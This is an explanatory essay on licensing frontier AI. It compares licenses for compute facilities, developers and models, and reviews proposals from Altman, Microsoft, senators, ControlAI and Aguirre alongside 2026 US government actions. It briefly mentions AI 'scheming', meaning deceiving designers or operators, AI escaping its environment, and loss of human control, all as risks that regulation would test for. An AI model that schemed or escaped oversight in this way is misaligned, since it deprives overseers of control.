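# Licensing AI Compute Facilities or Licensing AI Developers and Models

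## What would each kind of license cover?

AI licensing is a proposed form of regulation that would require government permission for certain work on the most capable AI systems. Proposals differ on what should be licensed. A facility license would cover a data center or computing cluster above a stated capacity. A developer license would cover a company that builds advanced models, while a model license would cover a single model and could be required before training, before release, or both. The idea drew wide attention in May 2023, when OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman urged the US Congress to create an agency that would license the development of advanced AI.

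### License, registration and liability

Under a licensing regime, the law bans an activity for everyone, and an authority then lifts the ban for applicants who meet its criteria, usually on conditions that last as long as the license does. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) defines AI licensing as a duty to "apply for and receive government approval prior to engaging in specified activities". At Altman's hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham supported "an agency that issues a license and can take it away". The power to revoke a license matters as much as the power to refuse one, because it gives the conditions their force. Both powers take a lot of work to set up, since officials need criteria for refusing applicants. Guha and colleagues expect that establishing a dedicated agency, eligibility rules and standards for testing models before they reach the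 market would take months, if not years.

Registration requires less than a license does. A company tells the government that it exists, or what it is doing, and can proceed without waiting for a response. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on taking office, worked this way. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes it as the first working example of a compute threshold, a quantity of computing above which a legal duty applies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the order's two main duties. Developers had to notify the government of very large training runs and share the results of their safety tests, and owners of very large clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing they held. Neither duty required them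 to get government approval.

Some registration schemes ban the use of unregistered models, which makes them look much like licensing to a developer. The difference is that a registrar has no grounds to reject a complete form, whereas a licensing authority can turn down an applicant whose precautions it judges inadequate.

Under liability, by contrast, a developer needs no permission and files no form, but a court may order it to pay if its model injures someone. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, traces support for licensing to a worry that some harms from advanced AI could be too severe to leave to rules that apply only afterwards. That reasoning justifies licensing only for some risks, and Sastry and colleagues accordingly advise governments to use controls on computing only where a risk warrants control in advance.

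### From chips to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. To make one, the developer, or a company it rents from, first connects specialized chips in a data center into a cluster so that they can work on one job. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the data centers behind advanced models contain tens of thousands of chips.

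The next stage is the training run. A new model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which start at random values and give it no abilities. The cluster feeds the model enormous amounts of data and adjusts the parameters until it can write software or pass an exam. Developers then improve the model with further rounds of training, for instance on people's ratings of its answers. Sastry and colleagues call this stage enhancement, and wrote in 2024 that it typically took much less computing than the first round. That proportion may change, so it would be unwise to build it into a law. A statute with a compute threshold also needs to specify whether enhancement counts toward the total.

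Once a model is trained, the developer's staff can test it or use it internally, and people outside the company may not know it exists. Releasing it is a separate decision. Developers usually keep the parameters and give customers access through a website or a software connection. They may instead publish the parameters, as Meta did with its Llama models, so that anyone can download and alter them. Models released this way are called open-weight models.

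A facility license covers the computing cluster. It starts before any model is trained and lasts as long as the chips run, whether they are training a model or answering customers. A developer license covers the company at every stage. A model license applies only at particular moments. If the law requires one only for release, it won't cover internal use or theft. Smith gives the example of a competing country stealing a frontier model that was trained on a poorly secured cluster. He notes that legislators could make permission to release depend on how safely the developer had trained the model. That would give developers a reason to take care from the start, but the regulator's check would still come too late for a model that had already leaked.

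### Who would hold the license

Different companies can own the chips, train a model and release it. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) treats providers of rented computing and developers of models as separate targets for policy, and *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* separates the licensing of AI hardware from the licensing of what people create with it. Smith uses the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI at the start of 2024 as an example. Microsoft, which supplied the computing for ChatGPT, would hold a license for its data centers. OpenAI would apply for a license to train a model in one of those approved data centers, and later for another to offer the finished model to customers.

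Other developers own their computing facilities. Sastry and colleagues name Meta, Google and Amazon as large enough to do so, while most developers rent from a cloud company or partner with one. A developer that owns its facilities would hold every license itself.

| | Facility license | Developer license | Model license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs permission | Operating a site above a stated capacity | Developing advanced models at all | Training or releasing one model |
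| Holder if the laboratory rents | The compute provider | The laboratory | The laboratory |
| Holder if the laboratory owns its site | The laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory |
| Revocation stops | Covered work at that site, for all its users | The company's covered development | Further training or distribution of that model |

A compute provider that rents out its chips knows who its customers are and can turn one away. When a laboratory trains a model in its own data center, no outside company can do this. Heim and colleagues therefore count firms that supply computing only to themselves as compute providers, and they insist that an AI company should not escape a provider's duties by describing its own use as internal. They define a provider as the legal entity that owns and operates data centers, but a facility license could attach to either the operator or the building. If it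 attaches to the building, each site has to reach the threshold alone, whereas a regulator licensing the operator could add several sites together, which matters when a developer splits one training run across them.

Developer and model licenses are easy to confuse because the same company would hold both. A developer license would let a company in good standing start its next model without new approval, subject to the conditions it has already accepted, while a model license would require it to apply again. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) argues that a frontier AI statute should target large developers rather than models or uses. It cites finance and insurance, where American law often regulates the firm because its products change so quickly.

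### How a training threshold relates to a facility threshold

Most proposals use computing to decide who needs a license, and they measure it in two units that look confusingly alike. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The total number of FLOP that goes into training measures the size of the run. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures how fast a facility can work. The two stand to each other as distance does to speed:

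Training compute (FLOP) = capacity (FLOP/s) × utilization × time (seconds)

Utilization is the share of a facility's theoretical capacity that a job uses. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for a license to train a model and 10^17 FLOP/s for a license to run a data center or cloud service. A site exactly at the facility threshold would have to run at full capacity for 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years, to perform the smallest training run that needs a license. Few developers would wait that long. To finish in 90 days at an assumed utilization of 40%, a developer would need about 3.2×10^18 FLOP/s, which is 32 times the facility threshold.

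The H100, an AI chip that NVIDIA announced in 2022, performs about 0.99×10^15 FLOP/s on the 16-bit numbers common in training. About 101 of these chips would reach ControlAI's facility threshold, and about 3,250 could complete the 90-day run. NVIDIA's datasheet lists a speed of 1,979 teraFLOPS, twice the figure used here, but that assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip saves work by skipping certain zeros. A footnote gives half as much without it.

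A university or a fairly small company could own a site with one hundred chips. NVIDIA supplies H100s in servers of up to eight, so thirteen servers would hold one hundred. Each chip draws at most 700 watts, so together they would draw up to about 70 kilowatts.

The footnote also points to a drafting problem in ControlAI's brief, which doesn't specify a number format. An H100 works faster on shorter, less precise numbers. With 8-bit numbers and sparsity, its specification rises to 3,958 teraFLOPS, so 25 chips would cross the same line. A statute that copied the brief's wording would leave a fourfold range open to dispute. The number of chips needed to reach the threshold also falls as chips improve. According to NVIDIA (2022), the H100's predecessor, the A100, managed 312 teraFLOPS on 16-bit numbers without sparsity, so a site needed about 320 A100s to reach the capacity that 100 H100s provide.

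A site just below ControlAI's facility threshold, running for 90 days at 40% utilization, would perform about 3×10^23 FLOP, or about 3% of the training threshold. Almost any run that needs a training license would therefore have to take place in a licensed facility, unless the developer divided it among many small ones. But the facility license would also cover a great many sites that could not produce a frontier model in any reasonable time.

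Executive Order 14110 struck the opposite balance. Its reporting duties began at 10^26 training operations for most models and at 10^20 operations per second for a cluster within a single data center, the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. A cluster slightly below that threshold could perform about 3×10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilization, three times the reporting threshold for most models. The order spared owners of smaller clusters from reporting, but the government then had to rely on the developer's word about any reportable training run on those clusters.

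Thresholds also become outdated quickly. Sastry and colleagues found that the computing used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that pace it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a fixed threshold that once covered only frontier models soon covers models well behind the frontier.

### Enforcement, evasion and entrenchment

One of three tests for comparing the licenses is enforcement, meaning whether a government can find those who need a license, check that they keep to its conditions and stop them if they do not. The case for licensing facilities first rests largely on enforcement. Sastry and colleagues point out that officials can detect, count and withhold hardware, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to control.

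A determined developer might evade a licensing requirement and still obtain the same capability. In an example from Guha and colleagues, the developer builds several models that each stay below a compute threshold and combines their outputs.

Licensing risks entrenching firms already in the market, because they can bear its costs more easily than newcomers can. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues treat this as the central tension in licensing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), and in an earlier brief they observed that some of the companies asking for licenses might profit from them. A low threshold is harder to evade, but it can worsen entrenchment by bringing more small firms under the law.

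## Who has proposed licensing, and of what?

### Altman and Microsoft in May 2023

Altman testified on May 16, 2023, before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. He recommended a new federal agency that would license any effort to build AI above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the license of a company that failed to meet safety standards. He did not give a numerical threshold. He also asked for tests of dangerous capabilities and audits by independent experts. The license would have applied to the company that built the model, and he did not propose licensing the data centers used to train it.

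Microsoft, OpenAI's compute provider, endorsed the proposal nine days later and extended it. *Governing AI*, by Microsoft president Brad Smith (2023), called for a new regulator that would issue separate licenses for highly capable models and for the operators of the data centers that support them.

The blueprint divides AI into layers that different companies may control, with applications such as ChatGPT at the top, the models that power them in the middle, and data centers at the bottom. Smith thought existing law could deal with most applications. A bank that used AI to choose among mortgage applicants, for example, would still have to obey laws against discrimination. He wanted new laws for the models and the data centers.

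To get a license for a model, a developer would have to notify the regulator before a large training run and assess the risks, with particular attention to dangerous or unexpected capabilities. The developer's staff and outside experts would test the model before release, and the process would include several checkpoints. The regulator could then limit the release to certain uses, depending on how much risk remained. The developer would have to keep monitoring the model after release.

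Smith set no threshold for these duties. He regarded training compute as a workable proxy for capability, but expected it to lose its usefulness as better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. He recommended starting with a compute threshold and soon replacing it with one based on what a model can do. Nobody had yet worked out how to write a capability threshold, and he said that it needed more research.

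In the blueprint, Smith proposed the data-center license as a way to enforce the model license. An operator would have to satisfy the regulator on cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and potentially on compliance with export controls. Smith did not define safety architecture, but it probably means equipment and procedures that let an operator step in when an AI system misbehaves, since he asks for that ability elsewhere in the document. He based the license on those for telecommunications networks, under which the state holds the operator responsible for ensuring that the network has the required capabilities.

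The two licenses would support each other. A developer could train or run a covered model only in a licensed data center, a duty that Smith called "know your cloud". The data center's operator would verify its customers' identities, as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. Smith suggested, as one possible approach, that the operator also tell the regulator if it noticed a customer using enough computing for a large training run. The regulator could then check whether the customer had a license for the model. A developer that built its own data center could apply for both licenses, but it would then be reporting on itself.

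Licensed operators would also have ongoing duties. They would exchange information about threats with developers and the regulator to protect models from theft, and would help enforce export controls as these changed. For sensitive uses, they might have to know who was using a finished model as well as who had trained it. Smith left open whether the operator or the developer should collect that information.

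He gave the facility license a second purpose that had little to do with frontier models. AI systems that controlled designated critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a water system, would have to run in licensed data centers. Developers would build "safety brakes" into these systems so that people could switch them off, and the data center would provide a second way to switch them off if the brakes failed. Companies other than large cloud providers could qualify for a license, such as a power company that set up its own computing facility.

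The blueprint contains no capacity threshold for data centers and no penalties, both of which a statute would have to settle. It is also inconsistent about which sites need a license, since one passage refers to testing and deploying models and others include developing them. Smith observed that running a model doesn't take the same highly specialized infrastructure as building one, and that companies run models in data centers in several countries. A license that covered deployment would therefore reach many more sites than a license for training alone, including some outside the United States. Microsoft would have held such licenses and rented out the licensed capacity, so it could be accused of proposing rules that would benefit it.

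### The Senate framework of 2023 and the bill of 2025

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the subcommittee that heard Altman, published their own framework. The first item in the one-page outline from the Office of Senator Blumenthal is a licensing regime. It would cover companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition.

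These companies would register with an independent oversight body and give it information about their models. To hold a license, they would have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting adverse incidents. The oversight body could audit companies that applied for a license. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and state attorneys general might be given the same enforcement powers. Its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. The senators also wanted people to be able to sue AI companies directly over breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms.

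This is mainly a developer license, because the conditions concern how a company runs its programs and the framework does not require approval of each model. It is broader than Altman's proposal in one respect. It has no compute threshold, so a small company selling a facial recognition product would need a license however little computing it had used. The framework leaves the oversight body to define "sophisticated."

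It also uses "register" and "license" almost interchangeably. Companies "should be required to register", but the next sentences attach conditions and mention audits of "companies seeking licenses". Auditing applicants makes little sense unless the authority can turn them down, so the senators probably intended licensing, not just registration. But the outline never states that the authority can refuse or revoke a license, and it names no penalty.

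The licensing paragraph does not mention data centers. The senators mention hardware only in a separate paragraph on national security, where they recommend export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries.

Two years later Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a more precise bill that required less. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would cover any system whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because the count includes integer operations, a developer could not avoid the law by switching number formats. At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, about 32,500 H100s could complete a training run of that size in 90 days. Unlike the earlier proposal, the bill would not cover facial recognition and other high-risk uses of smaller models.

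The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up an evaluation program, and developers of covered systems would have to take part. On request, they would give the department whatever it needed, which might include the system's code, training data and parameters. The department would offer classified tests, including attacks by specialists as skilled as a sophisticated malicious actor. It would look for signs of dangers such as loss of human control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, and "scheming", which the bill defines as an AI system deceiving the people who design or operate it. Developers would then receive a formal report on the risks.

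A developer that had cooperated could release its system whatever the report concluded. The bill bars deployment only by developers that fail to participate or to provide information, and it sets no standard that a system must meet. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) instead described a ban on deployment until a model met required safety criteria. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) is closer to the text. It describes the bill as a duty to disclose information and supports it with a few small reservations. By the definitions used here, the bill is therefore nearer to registration than to licensing, though it is a demanding form of registration that gives officials access to a company's most valuable secrets.

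The fine for breaking either duty is at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum. The duty to participate begins once a company takes steps to start a covered training run for commercial use, so a developer could be fined even if it kept its model entirely in-house. The bill defines "deploy" as giving anyone access outside the developer's custody, which expressly includes publishing a model for others to download. It also counts anyone who owns or substantially modifies a covered system as a developer, so a small firm that adapted a large open-weight model for sale could have the same duties as the laboratory that trained it.

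The threshold would be slow to change. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it and the resolution became law. At the recent pace of growth, the compute used to train frontier models could increase substantially during one such debate. The bill also does not specify whether enhancement counts toward the 10^26 operations.

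The bill leaves licensing for later consideration. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that recommends licensing requirements and certification procedures. The plan would also have to outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically and continuously, which would bring facilities into the senators' program for the first time. The plan would be updated annually, and the evaluation program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, joined as a cosponsor in March 2026, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. In June 2026 another tracker, Legisletter's *S. 2938*, still showed no action since the bill's referral to the Senate commerce committee. Other frontier AI bills before Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, would not require a license.

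### ControlAI and *A Narrow Path*

ControlAI's proposal goes further than any of these on facilities. It sets licensing thresholds of 10^25 FLOP for training a model and 10^17 FLOP/s for a data center, and its briefings for legislators add a third license for applications. In the United States, ControlAI would turn the government's AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator outside the Department of Commerce. Several commissioners would run it, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. Fees from the regulated companies might help pay for it, as they do at the Food and Drug Administration. ControlAI accepts that Congress might prefer to leave the institute in Commerce or move it to another department, but advises against the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies, where legal restrictions would make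 it hard to work with American companies. For Britain, it recommends a regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

A developer would need the training license before starting the run. To get it, the developer would have to submit a detailed plan for reducing the model's risks in its intended use, including a procedure for shutting the model down if the risks became unacceptable. This is better understood as a model license, although the briefing uses the phrase "licensing frontier AI developers", because the requirement applies to models above the threshold and the plan covers the model's use. The threshold is a tenth of the Senate bill's, so the license would have covered frontier models about 20 months earlier.

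To hold a compute license, a cloud provider or data center would have to track its hardware and verify its customers. The briefing mentions both providers and data centers but does not explain whether to add up the capacity of a provider's sites. A provider with ten sites of 2×10^16 FLOP/s each would need a license if their capacity counted together, but not if each site counted separately.

The application license has no equivalent in the other proposals. A company that wanted to build a product on a licensed model would declare the product's purpose and the sector where customers would use it. Approval would be automatic if the product closely resembled one that already had a license and the model had no significant new abilities. ControlAI says that without this license, a developer might seek approval for a harmless use in one sector and then sell the same dangerous model for everything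 else. Even with automatic approval, this license could apply to far more companies than the other two, because thousands of businesses may build on a single model.

ControlAI would also ban certain capabilities in all models, including licensed models and those below the compute threshold. AI systems would not be allowed to surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape from their designated environments, or improve other AI systems, and developers would need a strong argument that a system would not use its dangerous capabilities. Read strictly, the ban on improving other AI systems would even cover a model that helps an engineer write the software for training its successor.

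ControlAI's briefings describe penalties only in outline. In a version written for governments in general, a regulator could withdraw the licenses of a developer that violated the bans, delete its AI systems and pursue it criminally. A separate board could order the shutdown of a model or an application. The briefings give no figure for fines and do not specify what would happen to the owner of an unlicensed data center.

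*A Narrow Path* (2024), which ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote with several colleagues, gives the fuller argument for this program. It is a plan for preventing human extinction from AI, and it has three phases. The first is national laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The second is international institutions to keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states, and the third is research into AI that people can control. The licensing regime belongs to the first phase and has the same three licenses as the briefings, so it covers facilities as well as models. Cloud providers would have to be able to shut a model down in an emergency, and the regulator could revoke licenses permanently, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

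Readers of *A Narrow Path* objected that its ban on AI that improves AI was too burdensome. The plan's defenders replied that the ban applied only to systems found by mathematical optimization, not to software written by humans. One reader pointed out that ChatGPT is a product of mathematical optimization. The definition excludes most ordinary software but covers nearly all the AI that people now find useful.

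A more serious difficulty is that the plan would have every country give its regulator adequate independence from political decisions, which China's political system may not allow. Chinese agencies work under the Communist Party and face pressure from central ministries, local governments and favored companies. A regulator might at first overlook a small omission in a report on a training run, and eventually protect a national champion. Facility licenses are particularly vulnerable to local officials, who gain from investment in data centers and would do much of the daily enforcement. Under the national air pollution plan of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment, and this changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors.

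Outside inspection might substitute for regulators' independence. China's civil nuclear regulators also work within ministries that the Party leads, but the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects facilities alongside them under a treaty. An AI agreement could likewise rely on competent national officials and outside verification. Such verification would be easier to arrange for a building full of chips than for a company's internal decisions, but the plan does not provide for it in its first phase.

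### Release licenses, permits and caps

In April 2024 four senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, published a framework that would have required a license to release certain AI models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either broadly capable or meant for sensitive fields such as bioengineering. The regulator would have considered only whether a model had sufficient safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The license would have determined how widely the developer could share the model. A low-risk model might have qualified for open release, while a riskier one could have gone only to vetted customers.

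The four senators' framework would have required companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing to check their customers and report large purchases or uses, but it would not have licensed their facilities. Developers would have had to notify the regulator before training. The framework left Congress to decide whether the regulator would be a new agency, an existing department or a coordinating body. The main difference from the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of the following year is that the framework's regulator would have licensed the release of models, so it could have withheld a license after bad test results.

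The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote a complete model bill in the same month. The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration with the power to grant or refuse permits. It sorted AI systems into tiers by level of concern and reserved the heaviest requirements for the top tiers. It also called for monitoring advanced AI chips and giving the government emergency powers over dangerous systems.

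Three months later, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, described a similar combination in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Like Microsoft's blueprint, the regime it calls "AI Oversight" would require licenses for the hardware used to make frontier systems, for creating those systems and for releasing them.

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed hard limits together with licensing. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives example caps of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for inference (running a trained model). The inference cap equals Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold for clusters. No license would allow a developer to exceed these caps, whereas the thresholds in the other proposals mark the point above which a developer must ask for permission.

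Of these proposals, Aguirre's has the most careful method of counting computation toward a cap. *Keep the Future Human* includes every computation that could have affected the finished model, from data preparation to fine-tuning. If another AI model produced some of the training data, the computation used to make that model counts too, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the material. Suppose a developer trains one model with 7×10^26 FLOP and has it write the training data for a second, which takes 4×10^26. Each run is below the cap, but under Aguirre's method the second model's total is at least 1.1×10^27, which is over it. The rule settles the question of enhancement that the Senate bill leaves open, but it requires records that many developers may not keep, especially for data they bought or collected from the internet.

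*Keep the Future Human* also proposes moving part of the licensing into the chips. A user would receive permission for a set amount of training or inference, measured in time or FLOP, and the chips would need new permission once that was used up. If the amounts were small, the user would have to renew almost continuously, and an authority could turn a model off by declining to renew. This would give a facility license some of the precision of a model license, because the authority could stop one job without closing the whole site. It depends on chips with security features that the user cannot disable.

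### What the developers ask for now

OpenAI's position has changed since Altman's testimony. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's June 2026 federal blueprint, and none of the blueprint's three main points is a licensing requirement. OpenAI wants Congress to write recent state laws, including those of California and New York, into federal law and then override the states. It also wants to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, and to have the government prepare for AI's risks to computing, biological defense and cybersecurity. The center would evaluate models and measure how far AI systems had come in improving themselves. The summary gives it no power to refuse permission, a power that was the core of Altman's request three years earlier.

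All three leading developers have now published blueprints for federal legislation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. The advocacy group says that no existing law or proposal would require a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That claim is too broad if it includes ControlAI's proposed training license, which a regulator could refuse to a developer with a poor plan. It is accurate for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which requires developers to submit to testing but lets them decide whether to release their models.

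### The proposals by type of license

| License | Proposal | Threshold | Main conditions | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | Smith (Microsoft), 2023 | No figure | Cybersecurity, physical security, safety architecture, possibly export-control compliance | New agency |
| Facility | ControlAI | 10^17 FLOP/s | Hardware tracking, customer checks | Independent AI regulator |
| Hardware | *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, 2024 | No figure given here | Tracking and licensing of hardware for frontier AI | US government |
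| Developer | Altman, 2023 | A scale of capability, no figure | Safety standards, independent audits | New agency |
| Developer | Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | None | Programs for risk, testing, data and incidents | Independent oversight body |
| Model, before training | ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP | Risk plan with shutdown procedure | Independent AI regulator |
| Model, development and release | Smith (Microsoft), 2023 | Compute at first, capability later | Notification, risk assessment, testing, monitoring | New agency |
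| Model, before release | Romney, Reed, Moran and King, 2024 | 10^26 operations | Safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats | Left to Congress |
| AI system, by tier | Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Tiers of concern | Permit for the higher tiers | New administration |
| Application | ControlAI | Any use of a licensed model | Declared purpose and sector | Independent AI regulator |
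| Metered use of chips | Aguirre, 2025 | Caps of 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s | Renewed permission for each amount of computing | Not specified here |
| No license | Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | 10^26 operations | Participation in testing, disclosure on request | Department of Energy |

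## Does either kind of license exist today?

As of early December 2026, no US statute requires companies to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model, or data center owners to get permission before hosting one. The US government still held back models from two companies during the summer. It used export-control law against Anthropic, while OpenAI delayed its launch at officials' request. China has something closer to a standing license, but only for AI services offered to the public.

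### The American restrictions of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a voluntary review of such models. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. Because the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, a developer that took part might wait well over a month for its public launch.

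The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a weakness of a voluntary scheme is that a major developer could decline to join.

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to direct Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone. Microsoft president Brad Smith later told Fortune that officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, and had turned to export controls when the company refused (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*).

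The government never published its directive to Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concluded that the directive most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but it had never used one to cut off every foreign national from a product that was not previously under export controls. The government was reportedly concerned that users could get around Fable's safety controls. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

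The restrictions lasted 18 days. Commerce first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organizations from June 28, then lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic began restoring general access the next day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Anthropic no longer needed a license to export the models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, a report from a small news outlet, Commerce reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

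For those 18 days, a literal model license existed, though only for exports. The terms that ended it look more like a developer license, because they cover models the company has not yet built. If the AZB's report is right, Commerce also kept something close to a power of revocation.

OpenAI's case involved no known legal order. On June 26 it announced GPT-5.6 but gave access only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for this. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials would approve access customer by customer. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI scheduled it for the next day, 13 days after the preview began. Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls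 on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he now said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

### The dispute over "de facto licensing"

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. It says the administration now determines what standards a frontier model must meet, who may use it early and when it may be released to the public. It considers the review voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just watched Commerce take a competitor's best models off the market. That reading is plausible, but OpenAI has not said that it feared similar treatment, and it may have had other reasons to stay on good terms with officials.

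The think tank also calls the June 12 directive a stark contradiction of the executive order, but Commerce could use export law against Anthropic without breaching the order. The order states only that its own section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The directive does contradict the hands-off policy that the administration had been advertising. In May 2025, for example, Commerce had announced the end of President Biden's broader export rule for AI, saying that it would have stifled innovation.

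The administration describes all this as cooperation. The order refers to working "collaboratively with the private sector", and Lutnick wrote that Commerce had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is hard to reconcile with a voluntary program. Yet the White House has also resisted rules much milder than licensing. Utah considered a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state senate.

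Brad Smith's objection differs from the think tank's. He thought the government was right to act on an urgent cybersecurity risk, and he wants someone to assess frontier models before release. He complained that "what we really have right now is regulation without transparent or complete rules", and that an export control was the only tool officials had. His 2023 plan would have given them a tool designed for the job. Nolan adds that the government has not disclosed how it chooses trusted partners or which models it will vet next. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a statute to set out the process, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

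The administration reportedly finished the framework for voluntary reviews in early August. It had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was asking which models it covered. Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, warns there that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and refuse it to the other. The scenario is hypothetical, and he concedes that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

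In the autumn the administration moved toward self-regulation. On September 29 Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that the companies would monitor their models and submit to audits. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. On December 3 the two sides agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of December, and an independent committee of its board is to review its compliance by the end of January 2027. Neither the accord nor the deadlines give the government a right to refuse a release.

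The accord may lead to firmer rules. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads a task force that must report to Trump within 120 days of October 4, or by February 1, 2027. In October, Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting for developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Such a rule would require developers to disclose incidents, but not to ask permission.

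### What the law requires in Europe, the American states and China

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models without licensing them. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". ControlAI would require a training license at the same threshold. Under the Act, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, but can release it without waiting for the Commission to respond.

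The Commission's powers apply mostly after release. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and require developers to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers resemble a licensing authority's power to revoke a license. But the Commission has to build a case against a model already on the market, whereas a licensing system would require the developer to justify its model before release.

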